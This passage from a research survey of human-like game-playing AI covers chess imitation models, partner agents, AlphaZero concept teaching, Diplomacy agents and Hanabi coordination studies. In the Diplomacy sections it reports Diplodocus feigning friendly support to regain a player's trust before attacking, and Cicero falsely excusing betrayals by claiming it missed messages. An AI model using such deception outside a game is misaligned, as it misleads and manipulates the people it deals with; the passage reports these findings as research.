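Only part of that lead comes from knowing the time. More than a third of the test positions came from bullet games, which give each player only a minute or two, and Maia-3 had learned only from blitz. Under Maia-3's own test conditions, the lead shrank to 0.42 points. To isolate the clock's contribution, Dziwniel and Lu gave their model clock readings taken at random from other positions, and 4.3 of the 4.9 points in severe time trouble disappeared. They also trained two smaller models that were almost identical except that only one received the clock readings. That model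 was ahead by 0.73 points overall and by 2.45 in severe time trouble.

The clock matters more for the kind of mistakes a model makes. In positions where players were short of time, people blundered 11.6% of the time. The smaller model with the clock blundered 11.4% of the time, and an otherwise identical model without it 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the model with the clock a false reading that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0%. A model without the clock learns an average of calm and hurried play, so it plays too well in time trouble and slightly too badly the rest of the time.

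The models also differ in pace. People in severe time trouble took an average of 1.2 seconds per move. The model with clock information predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1. An opponent that took three seconds per move in a time scramble would be easy to recognize as a program. Dziwniel and Lu did not have people play against their model, so whether it feels more human is unknown.

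### Why a good predictor can be a poor opponent

The original Maia always plays the move it rates most probable, which tends to make a clone stronger than the people it copies. If 60% of players at some level find the right move and the other 40% make various mistakes, the clone plays the right move every time. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on human games played better than anyone in its training data when its sampling favored likelier moves.

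Sampling moves according to their probabilities restores the mistakes, but it can also produce mistakes that no person would make. If a model gives absurd moves a combined probability of 1% in every position, it has a 33% chance of playing at least one in a 40-move game (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The opponent will notice such a move, and it may lose a piece and decide the game, but it barely affects move-matching accuracy because it is only one move in 40.

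Zhang and colleagues tested these effects in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 Lichess players. They worked out how strong each program appeared from its results against players of different ratings. A perfectly matched program would perform at 1100 against players rated 1100, and at 2500 against players rated 2500.

| Program | Average mismatch, in Elo | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
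|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, drawing from its probabilities | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, most probable move | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed amount of search | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search adjusted to human thinking time | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

The version that always played the most probable move was far too strong for weak players. Zhang and colleagues had also set that version to imitate 2500-rated players against every opponent, so this result can't be attributed to the move rule alone. More surprisingly, it performed well below 2500 against players of that strength. The version that picked moves at random, weighted by their probabilities, suited weak players well but performed more than 350 points below the strongest ones.

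Strong players calculate ahead, and a network that picks moves without search can't fully reproduce their play. Carlson's finding that search improves predictions for Go professionals but not for amateurs suggests the same. Allie's search therefore simulates more continuations in positions where people would think longer. If the network predicts that a person would take t seconds, the search runs c × t simulations, with the constant c set so that the average is 50. The search also favors moves that people are likely to play, an idea that became central to work on the game Diplomacy.

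This adjusted search raised Allie's move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, but it raised its performance against 2500-rated players by almost 400 rating points. Two programs can predict human moves about equally well and still be very different opponents, because the few positions where they differ may decide the game.

Players could fill in a survey after their games. Among those who played Allie, 28.9% strongly agreed that it was human-like, compared with 24.8% for Maia. The gap in enjoyment was wider, at 38.6% against 27.5%. Several players praised Allie for avoiding the bizarre errors of weakened engines. One, rated 1139, wrote that a novice might miss a simple tactic but would never give up a queen for no reason. The survey compared two programs that imitate human play and did not include a weakened engine or a program trained by self-play, so comments like this one are the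 only evidence for that comparison.

Players also complained repeatedly that Allie blundered late in the game, and that it sometimes thought for a long time when only one move made sense. A player rated 2038 described a lost piece that "seemed to come out of nowhere". Zhang and colleagues point out that Allie's predictions become more accurate toward the end of a game, and suspect that players judged it differently because they knew it was a bot. But Allie could predict late moves more accurately on average and still blunder as players described. Late positions often contain forced moves that are easy to predict, which raises the average, while a single odd move can lose the game.

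### Sharing a side with a weaker player

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) turned chess into a team game to test whether a strong engine can be a good partner for a weak player. Each side has a senior and a junior member. The junior was usually the Maia network trained on the games of 1100-rated players, who are stronger than only about a fifth of Lichess users. The standard senior was a version of Leela rated roughly 3050 Elo, stronger than any human player.

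In the first format, a coin flip before every move decides whether the senior or the junior makes it, and the two cannot consult. The senior must avoid positions that require a brilliant next move, because the junior may have to find it. The second format, hand and brain, is popular among human players. The senior, as the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior, as the hand, decides which knight to move and where.

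Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of senior that take the junior's weakness into account.

The tree agent is Maia with search added. It looks ahead assuming that everyone will play roughly like an 1100-rated person, and it uses no superhuman engine.

The expector uses models of all the other players to estimate what will happen after each of its candidate moves. In the coin-flip format, the opponents move next and its own team moves after that. Either the senior (S) or the junior (J) could make each of those two moves, which gives four equally likely cases. If w is the probability of winning afterwards, as estimated by Leela, the value of a candidate move is

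¼ × [w(S,S) + w(S,J) + w(J,S) + w(J,J)]

The expector plays the move with the highest value. In hand and brain, for each type of piece, it averages the winning probability over the moves Maia is likely to make with that piece. This comes close to a best response to a human model, except that the expector calculates its response during the game instead of learning it beforehand.

The attuned agent does learn beforehand. Hamade and colleagues generated 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia and continued Leela's training on them. Leela's estimate of who will win then accounts for the moves Maia will make.

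Each new senior was paired with a Maia junior and played thousands of games against Leela paired with an identical junior. The table gives the share of points won, counting a draw as half. Two of the hand-and-brain results are ranges because the paper reports slightly different figures in two places.

| Senior | Coin-flip teams | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
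| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55–56% | 4.5–12.5%, depending on the format it trained for |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three compatible agents beat Leela in team play, although Leela easily beat them in ordinary chess. The tree agent, which scored half a point in a hundred games on its own, was the best in the brain role. Leela has the same problem as the player in Carroll and colleagues' cooperative game tree who expects perfect follow-up and ends up with the worst outcome. In the coin-flip games with the expector, each of Leela's own moves lowered its team's winning probability by 1.16 percentage points on average, and each of the expector's moves lowered its team's by 1.37. But the expector's junior lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's junior lost 4.21. The improvement in the junior's moves was therefore four times as large as the expector's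 own loss in accuracy.

The bottom row bears on whether human-like agents make better partners. Its senior, a second copy of Maia, resembled the junior as closely as possible and was by far the worst. A weak player gains little from a partner with the same weaknesses. The successful seniors played better than the junior and used a model of human play to predict its moves.

These scores reflect both how well an agent helps its partner and how well it exploits the weak member of the other team. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by building one expector that only set traps for the opposing junior and another that only tried to make its own junior's next move easier. The first scored 62.5% and the second 57.0%. The second figure better indicates how much a considerate partner adds, and it is still a clear gain over Leela. In hand and brain, the tree agent's choice of piece led its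 partner to slightly worse moves than Maia would have made alone, but the agent still won because its opponents replied with even worse moves.

The agents also worked with some unfamiliar partners. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players, although it used only the general Maia network closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead of Leela with 18 of the 23. Agents designed for a 1900-rated junior also worked with an 1100-rated one, but agents designed for the 1100-rated junior often failed with the 1900-rated one. In hand and brain, the attuned agent designed for the weaker junior scored 37.5% with the stronger one, possibly because such agents take risks to set traps that a better player avoids.

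The expector designed for Maia did poorly when the junior was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as Maia 1100, scoring 44%. A version redesigned for the new partner scored 55%. The agent had to be designed for the kinds of mistakes its partner makes as well as for how well it plays. If the same is true of human partners, a developer who used weakened engines as stand-ins for people would prepare an agent for the wrong errors.

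Hamade and colleagues did not test their agents with people. Every junior was a model whose habits stayed the same from one game to the next, whereas a person would learn from the partner's choices and might start to trust or resent them. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's experience gives some reason to expect the approach to work with people. He has said that when he plays as the brain with a weaker hand, he often chooses a worse move that suits his partner better. But the experiments measured only the team's results, not whether a person would enjoy having such a partner.

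### What people can learn from AlphaZero

A chess program can be a useful teacher without playing like its students. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but much of what it learned is familiar to human players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts inside its network, such as whether a king is in check or how safe it is. For each concept, they fitted a simple formula to calculate it from the network's internal activity. If the formula works for the trained network but not for one with random settings, the trained network has learned something equivalent to the concept.

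Many concepts passed this test. AlphaZero first learned the value of the pieces, settling on numbers close to those that beginners memorize. King safety and piece mobility became important later.

AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human ones. Almost all of the earliest recorded human games begin with the king's pawn moving forward two squares, and players added alternatives over the centuries. AlphaZero started by treating all first moves alike and gradually narrowed its choice. Separate training runs could also end up with different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the second reply between 85% and 90%. Each run had settled on one of the two by chance, as self-play agents do when choosing a side of a corridor. This does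 no harm in chess, because the opponent doesn't have to make a matching choice.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went on to look for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They compared the line of play that its search preferred with lines it rejected. They represented a concept as a list of weights v on the network's internal activity z, and looked for the simplest list that satisfied

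v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every step of the two lines. Such a v picks out something that the better plan has more of. The researchers also reversed the inequality, to find things that good plans avoid.

To find concepts that could be taught, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero through example positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could account for them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

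Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

All four improved their scores, from 0 to 5 out of 12, 4 to 7 out of 12, 3 to 5 out of 12, and 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and declined on 2.

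In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance slightly weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces a few moves later. The grandmasters called such ideas clever but "not natural", and one said a plan was hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

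The experiment was small and had no comparison group that studied other difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may therefore have come from learning to expect strange moves. Agreeing with AlphaZero on selected puzzles also does not show that the grandmasters would win more games. Still, the result fits with the improvement among Go professionals after superhuman programs appeared, and the program's influence is easier to trace here because the grandmasters' answers changed within a single study.

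The grandmasters, like the Go professionals, improved without a teacher that plays like a person, although Schut and colleagues had carefully selected the grandmasters' lessons. Tang and colleagues hope Maia-2 will lead to teaching tools for ordinary players, but they left building them to later work.

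## Diplomacy: when self-play learns the wrong conventions

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Only one of its seven players can win outright, but a player who never cooperates rarely does well. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers. Players start with three or four centers and the same number of units, and whoever controls 18 centers wins.

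Each turn, all players write down an order for each of their units, then reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, help carry an army across water, or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails without support, which can come from another player's unit. France might help England into Belgium this year in return for help next year, but no rule makes England keep its promise.

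Before each turn of the full game, players can send one another private messages. They use these to form alliances, make promises and attempt deception, according to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025). In the no-press version, players can't send messages and have to signal through their orders. Supporting a neighbor's unit that nobody is attacking, for example, has no tactical use but suggests friendly intentions.

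If a game ends without a winner, researchers usually score each player by squaring their number of centers and dividing by the sum of all players' squares. A player with ten centers, facing six players with four each, gets 100/196, or 51%. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

### An agent that learned without human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, too many to compare, so DORA's network proposes a short list of plausible combinations for each player. The program looks one turn ahead, estimates the value of the resulting positions, and calculates an approximate equilibrium among the listed options. It plays according to that equilibrium and trains its networks on the result. It finds options missing from the list by taking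 a promising combination and randomly changing the orders of a few units close together on the map.

The researchers first tested this method on a two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules but no allies. Top players of this version could practice against DORA as much as they liked before 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which players consider the harder side. It was still far from a perfect equilibrium, since a program trained only to find its weaknesses won about 86% of games against its best configuration.

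For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent at a table with six copies of another. Two of the agents they tested, DipNet and SearchBot, had learned from human games. Paquette, Lu and colleagues built DipNet in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) by behavioral cloning on a collection of more than 150,000 games. SearchBot, a later program, adds a one-turn search to its trained networks.

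| Single agent | Its six opponents | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A separately trained DORA | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which was alone |
| Human start, then self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start, then self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored more than an equal share against the weak DipNets, but less than half as much as SearchBot did. Against six SearchBots, it scored less than an equal share. But a lone SearchBot playing against six DORAs got almost nothing, so neither program is simply stronger than the other. Even a second DORA, trained by the same method from a different random start, did very badly against copies of the first.

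### Many equilibria, one of them human

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute these results to the number of equilibria in the seven-player game. Two players who would both gain by attacking a third still have to settle which of them attacks, which supports, and where. A support order has no effect unless it matches the other player's move exactly. Either arrangement works as long as both players expect it, like keeping left or right in a corridor. The conventions DORA settles on during training differ from the ones people follow.

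The scores show that the agents' habits are incompatible. They don't prove that each population has reached an equilibrium, because DORA's method guarantees one only in two-player zero-sum games and a few other special cases. The setup also exaggerates the effect, because six copies of one agent can work together against the outsider more smoothly than six human strangers would.

Lerer and Peysakhovich designed their mix of self-play and recorded actions for this kind of problem. The agent receives the usual reward plus a bonus that grows with the probability it gives to the recorded actions. Very few records can be enough, because the agent learns to play through self-play and the records only need to indicate which of a limited number of stable conventions the group follows.

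In one of their experiments, ten simulated drivers moved around a grid. In some self-play runs they all learned to drive on the left, and in others on the right. Adding twenty recorded actions, two from each driver, to self-play was enough for a new agent to learn the correct side, though a clone trained on the same twenty actions could not drive properly. In another experiment, a speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes. Adding a small number of recorded examples again led self-play to the right code, while a listener trained only by cloning did very badly.

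Recorded behavior can also lead an agent to a better convention than it would learn through self-play. In a third game, two agents could each collect plants for a small, certain reward or catch a stag together for a larger one. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting earns nothing until the partner does it too. New agents often learned to hunt together when given records of agents that had done so.

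All the partners in these experiments were programs that followed a stable convention. Human Diplomacy players vary more, so a few dozen recorded actions would probably not be enough to learn how they cooperate.

### The piKL rule

An obvious remedy is to train a clone on many human games and then continue with self-play. In the table above, the agent trained this way did very well against SearchBot. But Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results by freezing the human-trained network that proposed actions during self-play and stopping training early. When they returned to the problem in 2022, they found that agents moved further from human play the longer they trained, unless something constrained them.

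Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, use the human data whenever the agent chooses an action. In its simplest form, the rule of their method, piKL, is

P(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

P(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a. The human probability π(a) comes from a behavioral clone, and Q(a) is the reward the agent expects from that action. λ sets how much human habit influences the choice. If λ is very large, Q(a)/λ is close to zero for every action, so the exponential is close to 1 and the agent plays almost exactly like the clone. If λ is small, even slight differences in expected reward outweigh habit. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent calculates the right-hand side for each action, then divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

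Suppose people choose action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2, but B is worth 2 and A only 1.

| λ | 0.8 · exp(1/λ), for A | 0.2 · exp(2/λ), for B | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 1.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 43.7 | 596 | 0.93 |

If A and B were worth the same, the exponentials would cancel and the agent would choose B with probability 0.2 at every λ. The rule can therefore select a convention, because the choice between equally good ways of cooperating depends only on human habit. The agent can still abandon that habit when one way is much better.

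The rule also gives exactly the probabilities that maximize the expected reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's choices and the clone's. AlphaStar's training used a related penalty, mainly to help it explore, whereas Jacob and colleagues use theirs to predict people.

In Diplomacy, Q(a) depends on what the other six players do, so the program can't calculate it just once. It applies the rule to every player, recalculates the rewards from the resulting predictions, and repeats this many times, averaging as it goes. For each player, it considers up to 30 combinations of orders that people are likely to choose.

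For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search guided by a human-trained network, which has a similar effect to the penalty. In chess, a search of 50 simulations raised Maia's accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated 1100. In Go, search raised a network's accuracy at predicting professionals' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. In both games, the network with search won more than 85% of its games against the same network without it.

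Maia's developers had found that search reduced its accuracy, but they had used a standard engine's settings. The strength of the human influence seems to explain why Jacob and colleagues got a different result. When they reduced that influence to the lowest level they tried, accuracy for 1100-rated players fell to 47.4%.

In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a human penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. Playing somewhat like people therefore helped against human-like programs, but unlike in chess and Go, piKL didn't clearly predict people better than the clone did. Researchers later used the same kind of penalty in Hanabi, with an agent called piKL3, and in simulated driving.

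### Diplodocus at a table of people

None of these programs had played seven-player Diplomacy against people in a published test of self-play. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues ran such a test with Diplodocus, which combines piKL with DORA's self-play. Throughout training, a fixed model trained to imitate people keeps the predicted play of all seven players close to how people play. During games, Diplodocus predicts the other players' orders using values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and chooses its own orders using the lowest value. On the first turn it uses higher values, which make its openings more varied and more like people's.

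The tournament consisted of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour instead of by result, to discourage collusion. Four agents played 50 games each. Two were versions of Diplodocus, High and Low, named for how closely training kept them to the human clone. The third, BRBot, was an approximate best response to a human model, and the fourth was DORA.

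| Agent | Human data in training | Average score (± standard error) | Elo rank among 43 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger human penalty | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker human penalty | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Model of the other players only | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranking includes only participants with at least five games. Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is within the margin of error. The tournament is therefore stronger evidence that having some human data helps than it is for the best way to use it. In games among programs, where the errors were much smaller, Diplodocus did clearly better than BRBot, scoring 28% to 29% compared with 18%.

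DORA's score was also close to the equal share of 14.3%. With no training on human games, it did about as well as an average participant. That is a poor result, though not a complete failure, for a program that beat top players in the two-player version.

Three expert players then reviewed 28 games each, seven from each agent, without knowing which agent was which. They thought DORA started too many fights and was bad at working with others. One noted that it seemed to assume a neighbor would always make the best move, when a person might prefer revenge. BRBot tried to cooperate but did it badly. It signaled friendship to everyone at once, which made the signal meaningless, and sometimes supported moves that helped a neighbor take BRBot's own centers. An agent trained as a best response to a clone can learn to rely on the clone's particular mistakes, which may explain some of these orders.

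The experts also named the agent they found most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two chose the same version of Diplodocus for both. The third found Diplodocus-High the most human-like, "a boring human, but a human nonetheless", but wanted to work with it least because it seemed to look after only itself. That expert preferred Diplodocus-Low, whose reasons for changing alliances were easier to predict. This evidence is only suggestive because there were three judges, and they disagreed widely about other things. For example, one called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional and another called it very weak. They had also only read the games, so their answers about cooperation are guesses.

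Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy research, played against Diplodocus. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), he describes it using strategies that experienced players usually avoid. As Germany, normally an army power, Diplodocus built mostly fleets and left its border with France weak. Most French players didn't attack, because a naval Germany posed no threat to them. As England, it once gave up its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but it later recaptured the territory and finished in a strong position.

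Diplodocus could use human signals to mislead players as well as to cooperate with them. In one game, it entered one of Zijlstra's home provinces, then won back his trust by repeatedly supporting his units where they needed no help. When he began to cooperate and lowered his guard, it launched a crippling attack.

Zijlstra now retreats more readily to easily defended regions instead of protecting his home centers, and says this helped him match the program in one tournament. He suspects that copying its German opening would raise his average, but he still won't do it because he dislikes the risk of throwing away a good game.

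### Cicero and the game with messages

When players can exchange messages, an agent also has to make proposals that people understand and trust. In December 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They combined a version of piKL with a language model and trained Cicero on 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of those games included messages, nearly 13 million in total.

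Cicero predicts every player's orders from the board and its conversations with them. This prediction serves as the human probability π in the piKL rule, so a message can change the prediction and, through it, Cicero's own orders. After planning its orders, Cicero passes the language model an "intent", which consists of those orders and the ones it seeks from the recipient. The language model writes a message that fits the intent. Filters then discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would harm Cicero's position. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message.

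In one test position, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and moved its own armies away from the coast. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and kept its defenses in place. It also refused a proposal that would have left it exposed, because the rule it uses to choose moves takes expected reward into account, and accepting would have lowered that reward.

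Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It scored 25.8% on average, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Cicero's score was 1.8 times an equal share. The common summary, "double the human average", gives a higher ratio because scores in a game add up to 100%, so a high score for Cicero lowers its opponents' average. Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

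The researchers did not tell players that an AI agent was in these games. No message during play suggested that anyone had noticed, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. The short turns probably helped the agent go undetected, because people in a hurry also send confused messages.

### Whether Cicero won by cooperating or by tactics

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 further games to find out whether Cicero owed its success to its allies or to its moves, since a good score doesn't show which. Two to four people played in each game, and Cicero played all the other powers. This time the people knew that programs were present. Before each negotiation, they entered their planned orders, which the researchers could compare with their final ones. They also marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they believed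 were lies.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Comparing Cicero with people who played the same power is more informative. Cicero averaged more supply centers than people did with all seven powers. Its lead was smallest as Italy (4.1 against 3.9) and largest as Austria (7.9 against 1.0).

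Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient carried it out but had not planned to before the conversation. They used software to detect suggestions and promises in the messages.

| Measure | Messages from people to people | Messages from Cicero to people |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Messages with a promise the sender broke | 1.5% | 0.76% |
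| Messages the recipient believed to be lies | 7.1% | 14.4% |

Cicero persuaded people about half as often as they persuaded one another. In 180 separate games among copies of Cicero, communication made almost no difference. Agents using the best form of communication averaged 0.2 more supply centers than agents sending random messages, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy and has not mastered communication.

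The evidence that Cicero is strong at tactics is convincing, but it is less clear that Cicero cooperates poorly. Copies of Cicero already predict one another well, so they may have little need for messages. Neither this study nor the original one had people play against a silent Cicero, which would be the direct test. The measure of persuasion also puts Cicero at a disadvantage, because Cicero proposes only orders that the recipient is likely to give, and a proposal doesn't count as persuasion if the recipient had already planned to carry it out. Such a proposal may still help two allies coordinate.

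People took Cicero's messages for lies twice as often as they did each other's, although Cicero seems to have broken fewer promises than they did. The count of broken promises is rough, since only about half of those the software flagged were real. Zijlstra's account suggests one source of the distrust. Cicero's messages generally matched its plans, so when it was about to betray someone, its filters rejected every honest message as harmful and it sent nothing. Afterwards it often apologized for not having seen the other player's message in time. People make this excuse in the training games, and although it was untrue for Cicero, it usually worked the first time.

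Knowing that programs were present also changed how people behaved. They marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with 2.0% of their messages to one another (45 of about 2,280). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people felt free to deceive Cicero because they believed it held no grudges. Suspicion of programs could also have made people less willing to follow Cicero's suggestions, even good ones.

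The study also reports that people could reliably tell which players were Cicero. Their F-score, which combines the share of programs they found with the share of their accusations that were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But about two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so someone who labeled every opponent a program would score around 0.8. These games therefore give only weak evidence that people could recognize Cicero by its play or messages.

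## Hanabi: equal scores, unequal liking

Hanabi is a card game in which all the players share one score and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. An agent cannot do well at it unless its partners trust its hints, whereas a strong tactician can do well at Diplomacy even if nobody trusts its messages. Researchers have used Hanabi to measure how many points people score with different agents and, separately, how much people like playing with them.

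### Rules, hints and private codes

The deck contains 50 cards in five colors. Each color has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Players try to build one pile per color, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card on the piles, up to 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outward, so players see their partner's cards but not their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight tokens to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of one color or one number in the partner's hand. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a pile. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit on its pile. When the team has no lives left, the game ends and, under the published rules, the team scores 0. In some studies it keeps the points it had, so averages from different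 studies aren't always comparable.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the color and the number of all 25 cards they need to play, so they have to work out why their partner chose a particular hint. Even beginners do this in their first game. If the red pile is empty and a partner points out a single red card, the card is probably a red 1, because there would be little reason to mention it otherwise.

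Experienced players also use a tactic called the finesse, which needs at least three players. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara take turns in that order. Cara holds the red 2, which she can't play until someone plays the red 1. Ann tells Cara which of her cards is a 2, and Cara will assume that she can play it. Ben can see the red 2 and wonders why Ann would mislead Cara. The only sensible explanation is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, so he plays it. Cara then plays the red 2, so one hint has put two cards on the pile. If Ben doesn't know the tactic, Cara plays the red 2 too early and the team loses a life.

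Agents trained by self-play also read extra meaning into hints, but they invent the meanings themselves. One agent trained by Bard and colleagues used color hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard. Another used the choice of color to show which card to play. The agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves, but some scored almost nothing with any agent from a different training run.

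### How Other-Play removes some of the codes

Other-Play, the variant of self-play that Hu and colleagues illustrated in 2020 with the game of ten levers, is designed to prevent such codes. In Hanabi, the five colors are interchangeable, since swapping red and blue throughout a game changes nothing that matters. During training, the program shuffles the colors separately for each player, so a hint that one agent gives as "red" may reach its copy as "blue". A code in which red means "play your newest card" no longer works, because the copy sees a different color from game to game. Instead of maximizing J(π, π), a policy's score with its own copy, Other-Play maximizes the

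average of J(π, φ(π)) over all φ

where φ is one of the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways of relabeling the colors.

Shuffling the colors removes only codes that depend on a particular color. Numbers and card positions are not interchangeable in the way colors are; a 1, for example, has to be played before a 2. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* that some Other-Play agents use a color hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card. A person would need many games to work that out. Other-Play is also designed for a partner who has prepared to play with strangers, whereas Hanabi players often agree on conventions beforehand and discuss their games afterwards.

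Other-Play did help with human partners in a small early test by its developers. It averaged 15.8 points with people, against 9.2 for a self-play agent of the same basic design. These averages are rough because each person played only one game with each agent and the test used only two arrangements of the deck. Even so, the self-play agent's 9.2 was far below the 21.1 points it had averaged with separately trained versions of itself, so cross-play among agents that share a training method can greatly overestimate how well they will do with people.

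### SmartBot and Other-Play with 29 people

Siu and colleagues compared Other-Play with SmartBot, the strongest rule-based Hanabi program for two players at the time. SmartBot's programmer wrote common human conventions into its rules by hand. SmartBot tracks what both players know about each card and interprets hints accordingly, assuming that its partner follows the same rules. When Bard and colleagues paired SmartBot with self-play agents, it crashed every time because the agents made moves that its rules treat as impossible.

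The comparison can show how people react to a partner with familiar habits and to one that learned its habits without people. It doesn't test whether training on human data makes a better partner, because SmartBot learned nothing from recorded games.

The 29 participants each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. Nobody told them which agent was which, and the order varied. They rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end.

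Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709). With so few people and such variable scores, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Scores rose significantly from the first set of games to the second. Neither agent learned during the experiment, so the people must have adapted.

Participants' opinions of the two agents differed much more clearly than the scores did. They preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also thought it was the more reliable partner and the better player. Mental workload was the only measure on which neither agent was clearly better, and some participants found Other-Play undemanding only because they had given up on it. One complained that it "just throws away" the information it was given.

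The dislike came mainly from experienced players. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated SmartBot about the same as the ten novices did, but they rated Other-Play much lower on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding. On four of the five statements that Siu and colleagues checked, the gap between the groups was more than one standard deviation. They suggest that experts decide largely by recognizing familiar situations, so their experience becomes useless with a partner whose habits are unfamiliar. SmartBot and Other-Play differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove this, but it would explain why novices, who have less experience to rely on, hardly minded Other-Play.

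### What predicts whether people like an agent

SmartBot's advantage disappeared in a much larger 2025 study, in which Siu and colleagues analyzed games by 241 people, most of them from a general pool of research volunteers at MIT. Each person played four games with each of two agents, out of eight in total, and the first game with each was a warm-up. Participants then answered questions about teamwork, trust and predictability, and the researchers added up the answers to get a teamwork rating out of 35.

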